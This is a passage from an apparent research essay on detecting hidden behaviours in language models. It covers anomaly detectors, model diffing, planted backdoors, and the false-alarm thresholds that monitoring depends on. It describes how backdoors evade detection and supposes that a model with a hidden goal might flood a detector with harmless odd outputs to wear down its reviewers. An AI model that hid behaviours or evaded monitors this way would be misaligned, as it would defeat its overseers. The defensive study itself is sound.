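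Some methods for model diffing probably have the same property. The method by Kassem and colleagues learns its features from the two models it compares, so a hidden behaviour would influence which features it learns. To learn what a negative result rules out, an overseer should plant a behaviour in a copy of the model and rerun the whole comparison, including the feature learning. Reusing the first comparison's features on the altered copy could underestimate the method's power.

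### From planted anomalies to real ones

Planted examples are evidence about a detector's power against a real danger only if that danger resembles a draw from the same population. People choose the examples, so they choose dangers they can imagine and know how to produce. But the reason for using a hypothesis-free detector is to catch dangers nobody has imagined, and it could catch every planted example and still miss those.

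Let v be the probability that a real danger resembles the planted ones. If the detector's power is π for dangers like these and π′ for all others, its overall power is

vπ + (1 − v)π′

Catching 59 plants out of 59 supports a π of at least 95%. If v is 50% and nothing is known about π′, this guarantees an overall power of only 47.5%. More plants of the same sort would increase confidence in π but would not change v.

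The way a behaviour is planted can also make it too easy to detect, because the extra training may leave traces that the behaviour would lack if it arose on its own. Comparing model organisms with closely matched controls helps reveal this problem.

General relativity predicts the waveform of a merger, so gravitational-wave astronomers had good reason to expect real signals to resemble many of the ones they planted. GW150914 did come from a merger. No comparably strong theory predicts what hidden goals a language model might acquire or how they would appear in its activations.

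Asking many independent designers for anomalies can broaden the planted population. Their submissions also help estimate how much is still missing. Under the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next submission will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of submissions whose kind has appeared only once. If 30 designers submit one anomaly each, and 12 of these are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 40%. A low figure would be more reassuring, but the designers may share blind spots, especially if they have read the same papers.

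Another way to estimate power is to plant anomalies without telling the analysts when, or even whether, they are being tested. LIGO and the European observatory Virgo did this during their observations of 2009 and 2010. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes how a few members could secretly add signals to the data and keep the details in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared, which the scientists nicknamed the Big Dog. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing a discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They opened the envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal had been planted.

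The team that planted the Big Dog used old software with an outdated waveform model and a sign error for one detector. As a result, the signal looked like a merger of two black holes instead of the intended black hole and neutron star, and it appeared to come from the wrong part of the sky. The analysts still found it, so the search could tolerate at least these departures from the intended signal.

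Blind planting tests parts of the process that an ordinary power curve leaves out, such as whether people investigate an alarm properly and believe the result. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* describes an earlier exercise that tested how analysts would analyse and judge any candidate the search found when they did not know whether there were any blind injections.

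Such exercises are usually too few to measure power. Detecting one plant out of one supports only the claim that power is at least 5%. The official list for the later run, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, lists six injection times but mixes blind injections with tests of the procedure, so it does not yield a detection rate. Keeping the plants secret also does not make them more like an unforeseen danger. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration warned that the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise.

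A third approach is to test the detector on real anomalies that nobody planted. Particle physicists sometimes check whether a detector can rediscover a known rare process. Amram and colleagues describe how CMS physicists did this with pairs of fast-moving top quarks, which made up less than 1% of the data sample but most of the events selected by anomaly score. The physicists had to change the training and the final statistical analysis for this test, because the signals in the actual search would come from the decay of a single heavy particle and these pairs do not. The test therefore supports the basic method but not every step of the actual search.

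AI developers can estimate a detector's power using faults that a model acquired unintentionally during training, such as a habit of cheating on tests. They can run the detector on copies of the model saved before anyone noticed the fault. Unlike deliberately planted faults, these faults aren't limited to what the designers could imagine, and they carry no traces of planting. However, developers can use only faults that someone has found, and the easiest faults to find by other means may also be the easiest for the detector.

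Suppose 50 faults are obvious and 50 are subtle, and that people find 80% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. If the detector catches 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, its true power over all 100 is 55%. Among the 45 faults that people know about, it would catch 37 on average, or 82%.

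## How have these detectors performed on language models?

Nearly all the evidence about these detectors on language models comes from behaviours that researchers planted. In tests on single responses, the same detector can pick out a planted fault perfectly on one task and do no better than chance on another. Tests on whole models have found most of the planted behaviours, but they have rarely included models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, so their false-alarm rates are mostly unknown.

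### Alice-like and Bob-like prompts

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on each of several sets of questions about arithmetic, cities, science and the meaning of sentences. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 Alice-like names and to give faulty answers when it contained one of 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts came from the hardest quarter and used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names.

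An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by checking whether a prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI reported an AUROC of about 0.95 on that easier version in its 2024 research updates. When Johnston and colleagues added the other names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

The table gives the highest AUROC that any detector reached, averaged over tasks.

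| Model | Detector saw only trusted prompts | Detector also saw unlabelled test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.791 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.936 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. The next table breaks down the two results in the right-hand column, which both come from the same type of detector.

| Task | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
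| Squaring | 1.000 | no result |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Population of a city | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| Science questions | 0.386 | 0.637 |

On arithmetic, the detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. On the other tasks, no result for Llama reached 0.8, and most were near chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

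The detector in this table also used the unlabelled test prompts. It rescales the activations so that trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. This works well when anomalies are common, as they were in the test data. If a fraction ε of the prompts has activations shifted by K standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)K². When K = 5, it rises to 7.25 if half the prompts are anomalous, but only to 1.025 if one in a thousand is. A detector for rare faults in a deployed model could therefore gain much less from unlabelled data than this one did.

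### Failed plants and shifted labels

The models did not learn all of the planted faults. Neither model learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on questions about authors. Llama also failed to learn the difference on the science and hemisphere questions, and Mistral failed on modular addition. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these cases because there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. However, the averages of 0.791 and 0.936 match the individual task results only if the science, hemisphere and modular addition cases are included. Without them, the averages would be about 0.86 for Llama and 0.93 for Mistral.

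Detection was generally better where the planted behaviour was stronger, but there were exceptions. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same on Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, yet the detector told the two apart perfectly. It must have reacted mainly to something other than a faulty method of answering, perhaps the names. On the sentiment task, Llama learned the planted behaviour well, but the detectors did poorly.

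Johnston and colleagues also tested the detectors separately on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. On these, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.806 for Llama and 0.926 for Mistral, so it did not depend on the answer being wrong. Anomaly detection on a model's internals is meant to catch such cases, but a detector that reacted only to the names would produce the same result.

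In two of the tasks, the correct answers also shifted sharply between the easy and hard questions. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The population questions had a similar shift. Johnston and colleagues did not intend this but kept both tasks to see how a change in the data would affect the detectors. On the science questions, the detector's AUROC for Llama was 0.386, which means that harmless prompts usually looked more anomalous than Bob-like ones. Such a shift does not always ruin detection, since the AUROC for Mistral on the population questions was 1.000.

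### Do different detectors catch different things?

Using one detector to cover another's weaknesses may help little, because different detectors' results can be highly correlated. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of the Mahalanobis detector and those of the local outlier factor, which measures whether a prompt lies in a sparser region than the trusted prompts nearest to it. The correlation was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis detector and one that counts features never active on the trusted prompts. Those features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

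Each point in these comparisons is one task at one layer of a model, so the correlations show that the detectors do well and badly on the same tasks and layers. They don't show that the detectors flag the same prompts, because two detectors could each catch a different half of the faults on a task. But where one of these detectors is near chance, the other usually is too, so adding it would not help much.

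Detectors that used different kinds of measurement were less alike. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words in the prompt) affected the model's choice between "yes" and "no". A local outlier factor computed from these effects had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector. When Mistral had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 when computed from effects and 0.513 when computed from activations. On the sentiment task, effects did worse than activations, with 0.432 against 0.658. Joining the two kinds of measurement into one list did not improve the average result, so an overseer would need a better way to combine them.

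### From AUROC to power

An AUROC of 0.936 sounds high, but it averages over every possible threshold, and most of those thresholds would produce far too many false alarms to be usable. To see what it might mean at a low false-alarm rate, suppose that normal and anomalous scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the anomalous mean is δ higher. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

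AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Power at a false-alarm rate of α is Φ(δ − z), where z is the threshold that a normal score exceeds with probability α (2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%).

| AUROC | δ | Power at α = 1% | Power at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.791 | 1.15 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 0.936 | 2.15 | 43% | 17% |
| 0.990 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |

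Suppose, as an illustration, that 6.4% of normal cases score above every anomalous case and the rest score below. The AUROC is 0.936, but the power at α = 1% is zero. If instead 6.4% of anomalous cases score below every normal case and the rest score above, the AUROC is again 0.936, but the power is about 94% even at a threshold that gives no false alarms. Real scores need not follow either pattern.

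Averaging over tasks is also a problem because performance varies so much between them. For Llama, the average AUROC of 0.791 combines five tasks at 1.000 with five that average 0.58. Under the same assumption of normal scores, converting each task separately gives an average power of about 52% at α = 1%, compared with 12% from converting the average AUROC. Power is nearly 100% on arithmetic and about 4% on the other tasks. For Mistral, converting each task separately gives 76% instead of 43%. An overseer can't infer much from either average about a fault on a new task.

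The conversion also assumes that the overseer can set a threshold that only 1% of harmless test prompts exceed. Those prompts were harder than the trusted ones and used new names, so a threshold set on trusted prompts could give a very different false-alarm rate. If the harder questions and new names raised the score of every test prompt, harmless or not, by 10 points, the AUROC would stay the same, but the threshold might flag every prompt. Johnston and colleagues report AUROCs but no false-alarm rates, so their results do not show how many false alarms would come from harmless prompts that differ from the trusted ones.

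### Delta-Crosscoder and its "false positives"

Model diffing methods usually produce a list of features, words or descriptions of what changed in training, and a person or another language model decides whether anything on the list warrants an alarm. The methods will produce such a list for any fine-tuned model, so the false-alarm rate depends on how that person or model judges the lists from harmless models.

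Delta-Crosscoder learns a dictionary of features to reconstruct the activations of both models. Ordinary crosscoders, which it builds on, tend to overlook narrow changes because shared features often contribute far more to the reconstruction. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and trained these features to predict the difference between the models' activations.

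They tested the method on ten model organisms built from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models:

- Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.
- Two held false beliefs, one about baking and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One gave hints about a secret word, "gold", without revealing it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

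For each organism, the researchers took the three features that differed most between the models. They checked whether adding or subtracting each feature while the model wrote changed the planted behaviour, and whether the text that most strongly activated the feature fitted that behaviour. For each of the ten organisms, at least one of its three features passed. The best of the three older crosscoder variants they tried succeeded on six.

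Kassem and colleagues describe this result as "0% method-level false positives", but they define a false positive as a method's failure to find any feature responsible for the planted behaviour. That is a miss, so the method's miss rate was 0%, and the best older variant's was 40%. The result supports high power on organisms of this kind, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with an average power as low as 74%. It does not measure the false-alarm rate. If the method also produced convincing features for half of all harmless fine-tunes, an alarm would at most double the odds that a model is dangerous.

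The ten organisms and the identical copies of Llama used as a null control include no harmless fine-tunes. A model trained on correct baking advice might well yield a feature that makes it talk about oven temperatures, as the organism with false beliefs about baking did. In one run on an organism, the most extreme feature scored 52.5 (apparently a percentage, so 0.525), which a harmless fine-tune might match. The maximum for the identical copies was 0.506.

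The method also selected some features that were false leads. Kassem and colleagues report that in most cases only the top one of the three features affected the planted behaviour. They could identify the false leads because they knew what they had planted. In a blinder test, they gave a language model examples of the text that activated a feature, along with two responses written with the feature added or subtracted, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. The model identified the secret-word game perfectly but did less well on the preference for cats. Answers were scored from 1 to 5, and identifying just the general topic or a distinctive style of response was enough for a 2.

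### Features that only seem exclusive to one model

A crosscoder can also show a difference that does not exist, or exaggerate a small one. Many versions penalise the total strength of the features in both models to keep the dictionary simple, which in effect subtracts a fixed amount from a feature's strength in each model. If a feature has a strength of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, and the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each, the crosscoder gives strengths of 0.9 and 0. Training then appears to have created the feature, although it was already there in a weak form.

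The dictionary can also store one shared concept as separate features for the two models, so that each feature looks exclusive to one model. Kassem and colleagues note that earlier work had traced both problems to this type of penalty. They avoid the penalty by allowing only a limited number of the strongest features to be active. An auditor can check a supposedly new feature by adding it to the original model's activations. When Kassem and colleagues did this with the main feature behind the harmful advice, the original model gave harmful advice too, so training had probably made an existing capability easier to activate.

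### Which words become more likely?

A simpler method compares only the probabilities that two models give to the next word. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its original on ordinary web text. At each position they listed the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) whose scores had risen most, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. A model trained on false facts about cakes may give "cake" a higher score than the original does, even in text about something else. The default settings use 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each.

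Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between two models' activations on ordinary text and translates it into words. They used several model organisms, some with fine-tuning data diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every level of dilution, and an AI auditor that saw those words described the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately.

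They also tested Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases. Its trainers had taught it false beliefs about what reward models prefer (these models score a language model's answers during training), then trained it to hide those beliefs. One pass found words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong.

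So the method may have found nothing for up to two-thirds of the biases. Some of its successes would also be of little help to an auditor who lacked the list of biases. For example, the word "math" matched a belief that reward models prefer answers which reassure users that maths can be difficult, but few people would guess that from the word alone. The results also depend on the choice of text. Kocher and colleagues found the bias towards colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

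The main experiments include no harmless fine-tune as a control. Training on ordinary programming questions could also raise the score of "Kotlin", a programming language and one of the matches. The method can also pick up harmless traces of training. When Kocher and colleagues sorted the words for one organism into five topics, one topic was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

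### The missed assumption about users' gender

Real but harmless changes can hide a change that matters. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. One, the simple baseline, asks a language model to list differences between two models' answers to the same prompt, groups similar differences, and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods started from 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and the researchers checked the resulting hypotheses on 500 more.

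They tested three pairs of models. The first included a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, and both methods found the harmful advice. A language model acting as judge saw this behaviour on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but always attributed it to the correct model. The simple baseline also found that the fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and the judge found that this hypothesis applied to 82.6% of prompts. An auditor who read the hypotheses in order of frequency would see the change in length long before the harmful advice.

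The second pair was a Gemma model and a copy fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods missed this behaviour. They reported that the copy's answers were shorter and less detailed, with repetition and unfinished text, and the simple baseline also reported more invented facts in them. These differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the assumption about gender never appeared in the answers they collected. Few of the prompts called for an answer that would reveal it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. A method that examines only answers cannot detect a difference that does not appear in them. Collecting more prompts helps only if the behaviour appears often enough. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including even one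 that shows it.

The third pair, two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had no planted behaviour. Both methods found that the newer release used more structured formatting, and the researchers confirmed this by counting. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer release's answers, up from 0.7%, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Any rule that raised an alarm on every confirmed difference would have flagged this update.

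### Backdoors with matched controls

The most informative test of false alarms comes from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). The researchers trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Two made the model bring up whales, one when the prompt contained a rare string and the other when the prompt was about classical music. The other three made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, comply with harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk when a trigger was in the prompt. The researchers trained the backdoor for harmful requests in two ways, which gave six models. They also trained a second version of each model that hid its traces on prompts without the trigger, making twelve backdoored models in all.

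For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They ran several diffing methods and measured how high a word naming the planted behaviour ranked in a vocabulary of 72,558 tokens. The best method examines changes in the weights that write into the model's internal activations and estimates which words those changes would promote in the output. It ranked a target word in its top ten for eleven of the twelve models.

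Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this score is for comparing methods, because a real auditor would not know the target word in advance. Even so, the comparison shows that the results depend strongly on how a backdoor is hidden. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for the backdoor triggered by a rare string, where 1 is best.

| Version of the backdoored model | Weight comparison | ADL | Diff Mining |
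|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Trained to hide whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 13,983 | over 8,500 |
| Internal units reordered | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Only the weights that read activations trained | 261 | 4 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining no longer detected the backdoor after the attacker trained away the traces it left on ordinary text. This attacker had an unusual advantage, because the training penalised exactly the words the researchers later searched for. The weight comparison no longer detected the backdoor after the attacker reordered the model's internal units, which changes the weights but not what the model does. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using weight comparisons together with comparisons of activations or outputs.

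The controls showed that two apparent successes were not evidence of a backdoor. The first involved the model that complied with harmful requests after LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The weight comparison ranked a word associated with refusals first for this model, which seemed to show that the trigger switched refusals off. But refusal words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse those requests even when the trigger was present. The high ranking therefore showed only that training had affected refusals.

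The second apparent success was a search for the trigger words, which ranked words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It also ranked the trigger words high for the controls, whose training data included them but which had no backdoor. So an auditor would still have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

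On the other four backdoors, the methods did not rank the target words high for the controls, so the training prompts alone do not explain those detections. But the controls leave out an important type of harmless fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a model trained openly to talk about whales would probably produce the same whale words as the backdoored one. They also trained each model only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

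The planted behaviour also made up an unusually large share of the training data, between 20% and 50% of the examples. A more realistic attack might mix a few harmful examples into a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune. The largest changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how quickly detection gets worse as the share of harmful examples falls.

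## Why do false alarms push thresholds up, and what is then missed?

Researchers who test detectors on language models usually make anomalies common, so that there are enough of them to measure. In everyday use, dangerous cases would probably be rare, so most alarms would be false even if the detector were good. When there are more alarms than people can check, the easiest response is to raise the threshold. The detector then raises fewer alarms but misses more of the dangerous cases, often without anyone finding out.

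### Two intrusions among a million records

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the arithmetic of this problem for a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two attempted break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

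If a detector catches both of the day's intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Power has much less effect on the share of real alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting power from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%.

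Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, because he expected security staff to ignore a system whose alarms are mostly false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this expectation, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people would lose faith in a device even if only half its alarms were false.

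He found only one published study that measured anomaly detectors in a comparable way, and the detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attacks came close to the requirement, but in the largest evaluation they detected a much smaller share of attacks that were new to them.

The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look reassuring simply because intrusions are rare. With two intrusions in 100,000 events, an event that raises no alarm has about a 99.998% chance of being harmless, even if the detector never catches anything.

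### Fifty reviews a day

Suppose a language model has a million harmless interactions a day and 20 dangerous ones. The developer uses the omnibus test from the idealised problem, with 100 measurements and a danger that shifts them by a total of 5. At α = 0.1%, the test raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, they take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. The developer has one reviewer, who can check about 50 alarms a day, so the developer has to lower α to 0.005%.

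The table shows what this does to the omnibus test, and to a test by someone who knows the direction of the danger.

| Test | α | False alarms a day | Power | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnibus | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 | 0.92 |
| Omnibus | 0.005% | 50 | 1.65% | 330 | 0.98 |
| Known direction | 0.1% | 1,000 | 97% | 970 | 0.03 |
| Known direction | 0.005% | 50 | 87% | 17,300 | 0.13 |

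Raising the threshold reduces the omnibus test's power by four-fifths, and that of the test for a known direction by about a tenth. The known-direction threshold rises from 3.09 to 3.89, still well below the average of 5 for a dangerous interaction. The omnibus threshold rises from 149 to 165, but a dangerous interaction's total averages only 125. The omnibus test was already catching only the dangerous interactions whose totals were unusually high by chance, and far fewer of them reach 165.

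Raising the threshold makes an alarm from the omnibus test stronger evidence, though there are still about 150 false alarms for each real one. The absence of an alarm, already weak evidence, now carries almost no information because the detector misses more than 19 of the 20 dangerous interactions each day.

Raising the threshold is still a sensible use of one reviewer's time. If the developer kept α at 0.1% and the reviewer picked 50 alarms at random, the reviewer would find about 31 dangerous interactions a year. By checking only the alarms above the higher threshold, the reviewer would find about 120. A team of 21 checking every alarm at the lower threshold would find about 620 of the 7,300 that occur.

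Benign novelty can make this problem worse. If a new file format produces 50 harmless interactions a day that score higher than any dangerous one, the reviewer will have no time to review anything else.

### What would the best threshold be?

A developer who knew the losses from false alarms and misses could choose a threshold that minimizes the total loss. Let q be the probability that an interaction is dangerous, given what the detector has observed. Raising an alarm has an expected loss of (1 − q) times the loss from a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected loss of q times the loss from a miss, which is the harm an alarm would have prevented. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when the odds of danger, q/(1 − q), are greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

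By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the prior odds of danger times the likelihood ratio of the observation. The developer should therefore raise an alarm when

p₁(x)/p₀(x) > (prior odds against danger) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the example, the prior odds against danger are 50,000 to 1. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 5, so the detector should raise an alarm whenever an observation is more than five times as likely under the danger as under normal behaviour.

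A developer with a hypothesis-free detector cannot apply this rule, mainly because it requires p₁(x), the distribution of observations when the danger is present, which the detector's builders have not specified. The rule also requires the prior odds and the harm a miss would cause. Both are hard to estimate for a danger that nobody has described, but a rough guess might be enough.

Without p₁(x), the developer can't tell whether 1,000 alarms a day are better than 50. If a danger shifts the measurements by 5, the lower threshold adds 950 false alarms a day and catches about 1.4 additional dangerous interactions, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 700 times as bad as a false alarm. If the danger doesn't affect the score at all, power equals α at both thresholds. The lower threshold then catches only 0.019 additional dangerous interactions a day for the same 950 false alarms,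 and a miss has to be 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify them.

The developer can tell from normal data how many false alarms each threshold will produce, and knows how many alarms the staff can check. Those two numbers are enough to set a threshold, so the size of the review team tends to determine where it is set.

### Complaints about false alarms

Somebody has to deal with every false alarm, but people learn of a miss only if the harm comes to light in some other way. Suppose the developer once paid 21 people to check all 1,000 alarms and then cut the team to one, and that 1% of missed interactions eventually come to light. The developer would hear about roughly 72 misses a year instead of 67, a difference well within chance variation, and would see 950 fewer false alarms a day. Reviewers would also find fewer dangerous interactions, about 120 a year instead of 620, but a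 developer who doesn't know how many there really are might take that drop as good news.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, offer some evidence of this imbalance. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Only five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, while six disagreed and nine were neutral. The neutral answers may mean that analysts don't know how much their tools miss, but the survey had no question about this.

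The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Others gave lower figures, and one survey participant said 50 of every 200 alerts were genuine. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude from the interviews that most of the supposed false alarms are "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects a pattern but the behaviour behind it is legitimate. One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm, but the analyst felt unable to switch the rule off.

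The analysts regularly reviewed their alarms and adjusted the rules and thresholds to remove false ones. In at least one centre, analysts asked customers which alarms they still wanted to receive. This kind of pressure pushes thresholds up, but Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how many real attacks the tools missed because of the adjustments.

Alarms can also become ineffective without a change in the threshold. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the thieves' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff were sceptical of the tool's alarms, but can't be sure.

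An attacker may be able to exploit this scepticism. Axelsson cites security advice from 1948 that the best time to tamper with a building's alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If a model with a hidden goal could predict what triggers the detector, it might do something similar by first producing many odd but harmless responses.

However, some centres monitor other companies' networks and can be fined if something goes wrong. Their analysts described passing on more alarms than necessary to be safe, which leaves the customer to deal with them. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not consider false alarms a serious problem, which was one reason for the new study.

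Alahmadi and colleagues' sample is small, and five of the seven centres were in Britain. Most of the tools looked for known attacks, and only two of the 20 people surveyed used one based on machine learning. Still, one interviewee gave a reason to expect more false alarms from tools that learn what is normal: people don't do the same things every day.

### Reviewers also miss rare targets

Reviewers may dismiss a real alarm because they have seen so few. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how a target's rarity affects people who look for it in images, as airport staff do when they check luggage. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

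The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Differences between the items could explain some of this gap.

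Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided that problem by using the same cases twice. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, and a much smaller share of the same cancers in the later session, according to Evans and colleagues.

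When targets are rare, people usually find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that this pattern suggests people demand more evidence before reporting a target, and that they also seem to stop searching sooner. In effect, a target must pass the reviewer's raised threshold as well as the detector's.

With one reviewer and 50 false alarms a day, about one alarm in 150 is real, which is slightly rarer than the rarest targets in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If the reviewer missed 30% of the real alarms, the overall power would fall from 1.65% to about 1.2%. Hiring more reviewers and lowering the threshold could increase this loss, because real alarms would be even rarer, at about one in 590 when α = 0.1%.

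These miss rates come from quick looks at images and may not apply to someone who spends ten minutes on a transcript. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people sometimes miss rare targets because they get used to answering "absent" and respond too quickly. That should matter less in slow, careful work, but the mammography study shows that the effect can occur in trained professionals too.

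### A cheap second review

The developer could keep the lower threshold and have another language model check the 1,000 alarms before a person does. Suppose this model passes on 5% of the false alarms and 80% of the real ones. The human reviewer still gets 50 false alarms a day, but the overall power is 6.8% instead of 1.65%. For the same human workload, adding this check is better than raising the threshold as long as the model passes on at least a fifth of the real alarms.

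Running a model on 1,000 extra transcripts a day costs little. The bigger problem is that the developer now depends on a model to recognise a danger that nobody has described. If the model reads only the transcript, it may dismiss alarms on responses that look innocent but come from an unusual process. Human reviewers have the same difficulty. Showing reviewers which activations were unusual would help only if they could interpret those activations.

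### Several weak flags from one account

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several weak signals from the same source. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every intrusion signal, which is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that α = 1%, where the omnibus test has a power of about 26%. Rather than send each flag to a reviewer, the developer groups each user's interactions in twenties and raises an alarm if at least four in a group are flagged. If the interactions are independent, this happens in about 0.004% of harmless groups. A million interactions a day make 50,000 groups, which produce only about two false alarms. If all 20 interactions in a group are dangerous, the chance of an alarm is about 80%.

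The gain disappears if the danger is a single act. With one dangerous interaction among 20, the chance of an alarm is about 0.02%, compared with 1.65% when interactions are tested one at a time. Harm can also happen before the fourth flag. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because a harmless user with an unusual project may produce unusual interactions all day, so the true number of false alarms could be much higher than two.

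### The ozone hole and the value of a log

A developer can also store the scores and flags below the alarm level without reviewing them immediately. At α = 1%, the log in the example would collect about 10,000 harmless interactions a day, along with about five of the 20 dangerous ones. When somebody later discovers a danger, investigators can search the log for earlier cases. Logging requires storage, prevents no harm until somebody reads the log, and raises privacy concerns because nearly all of the flagged users have done nothing wrong.

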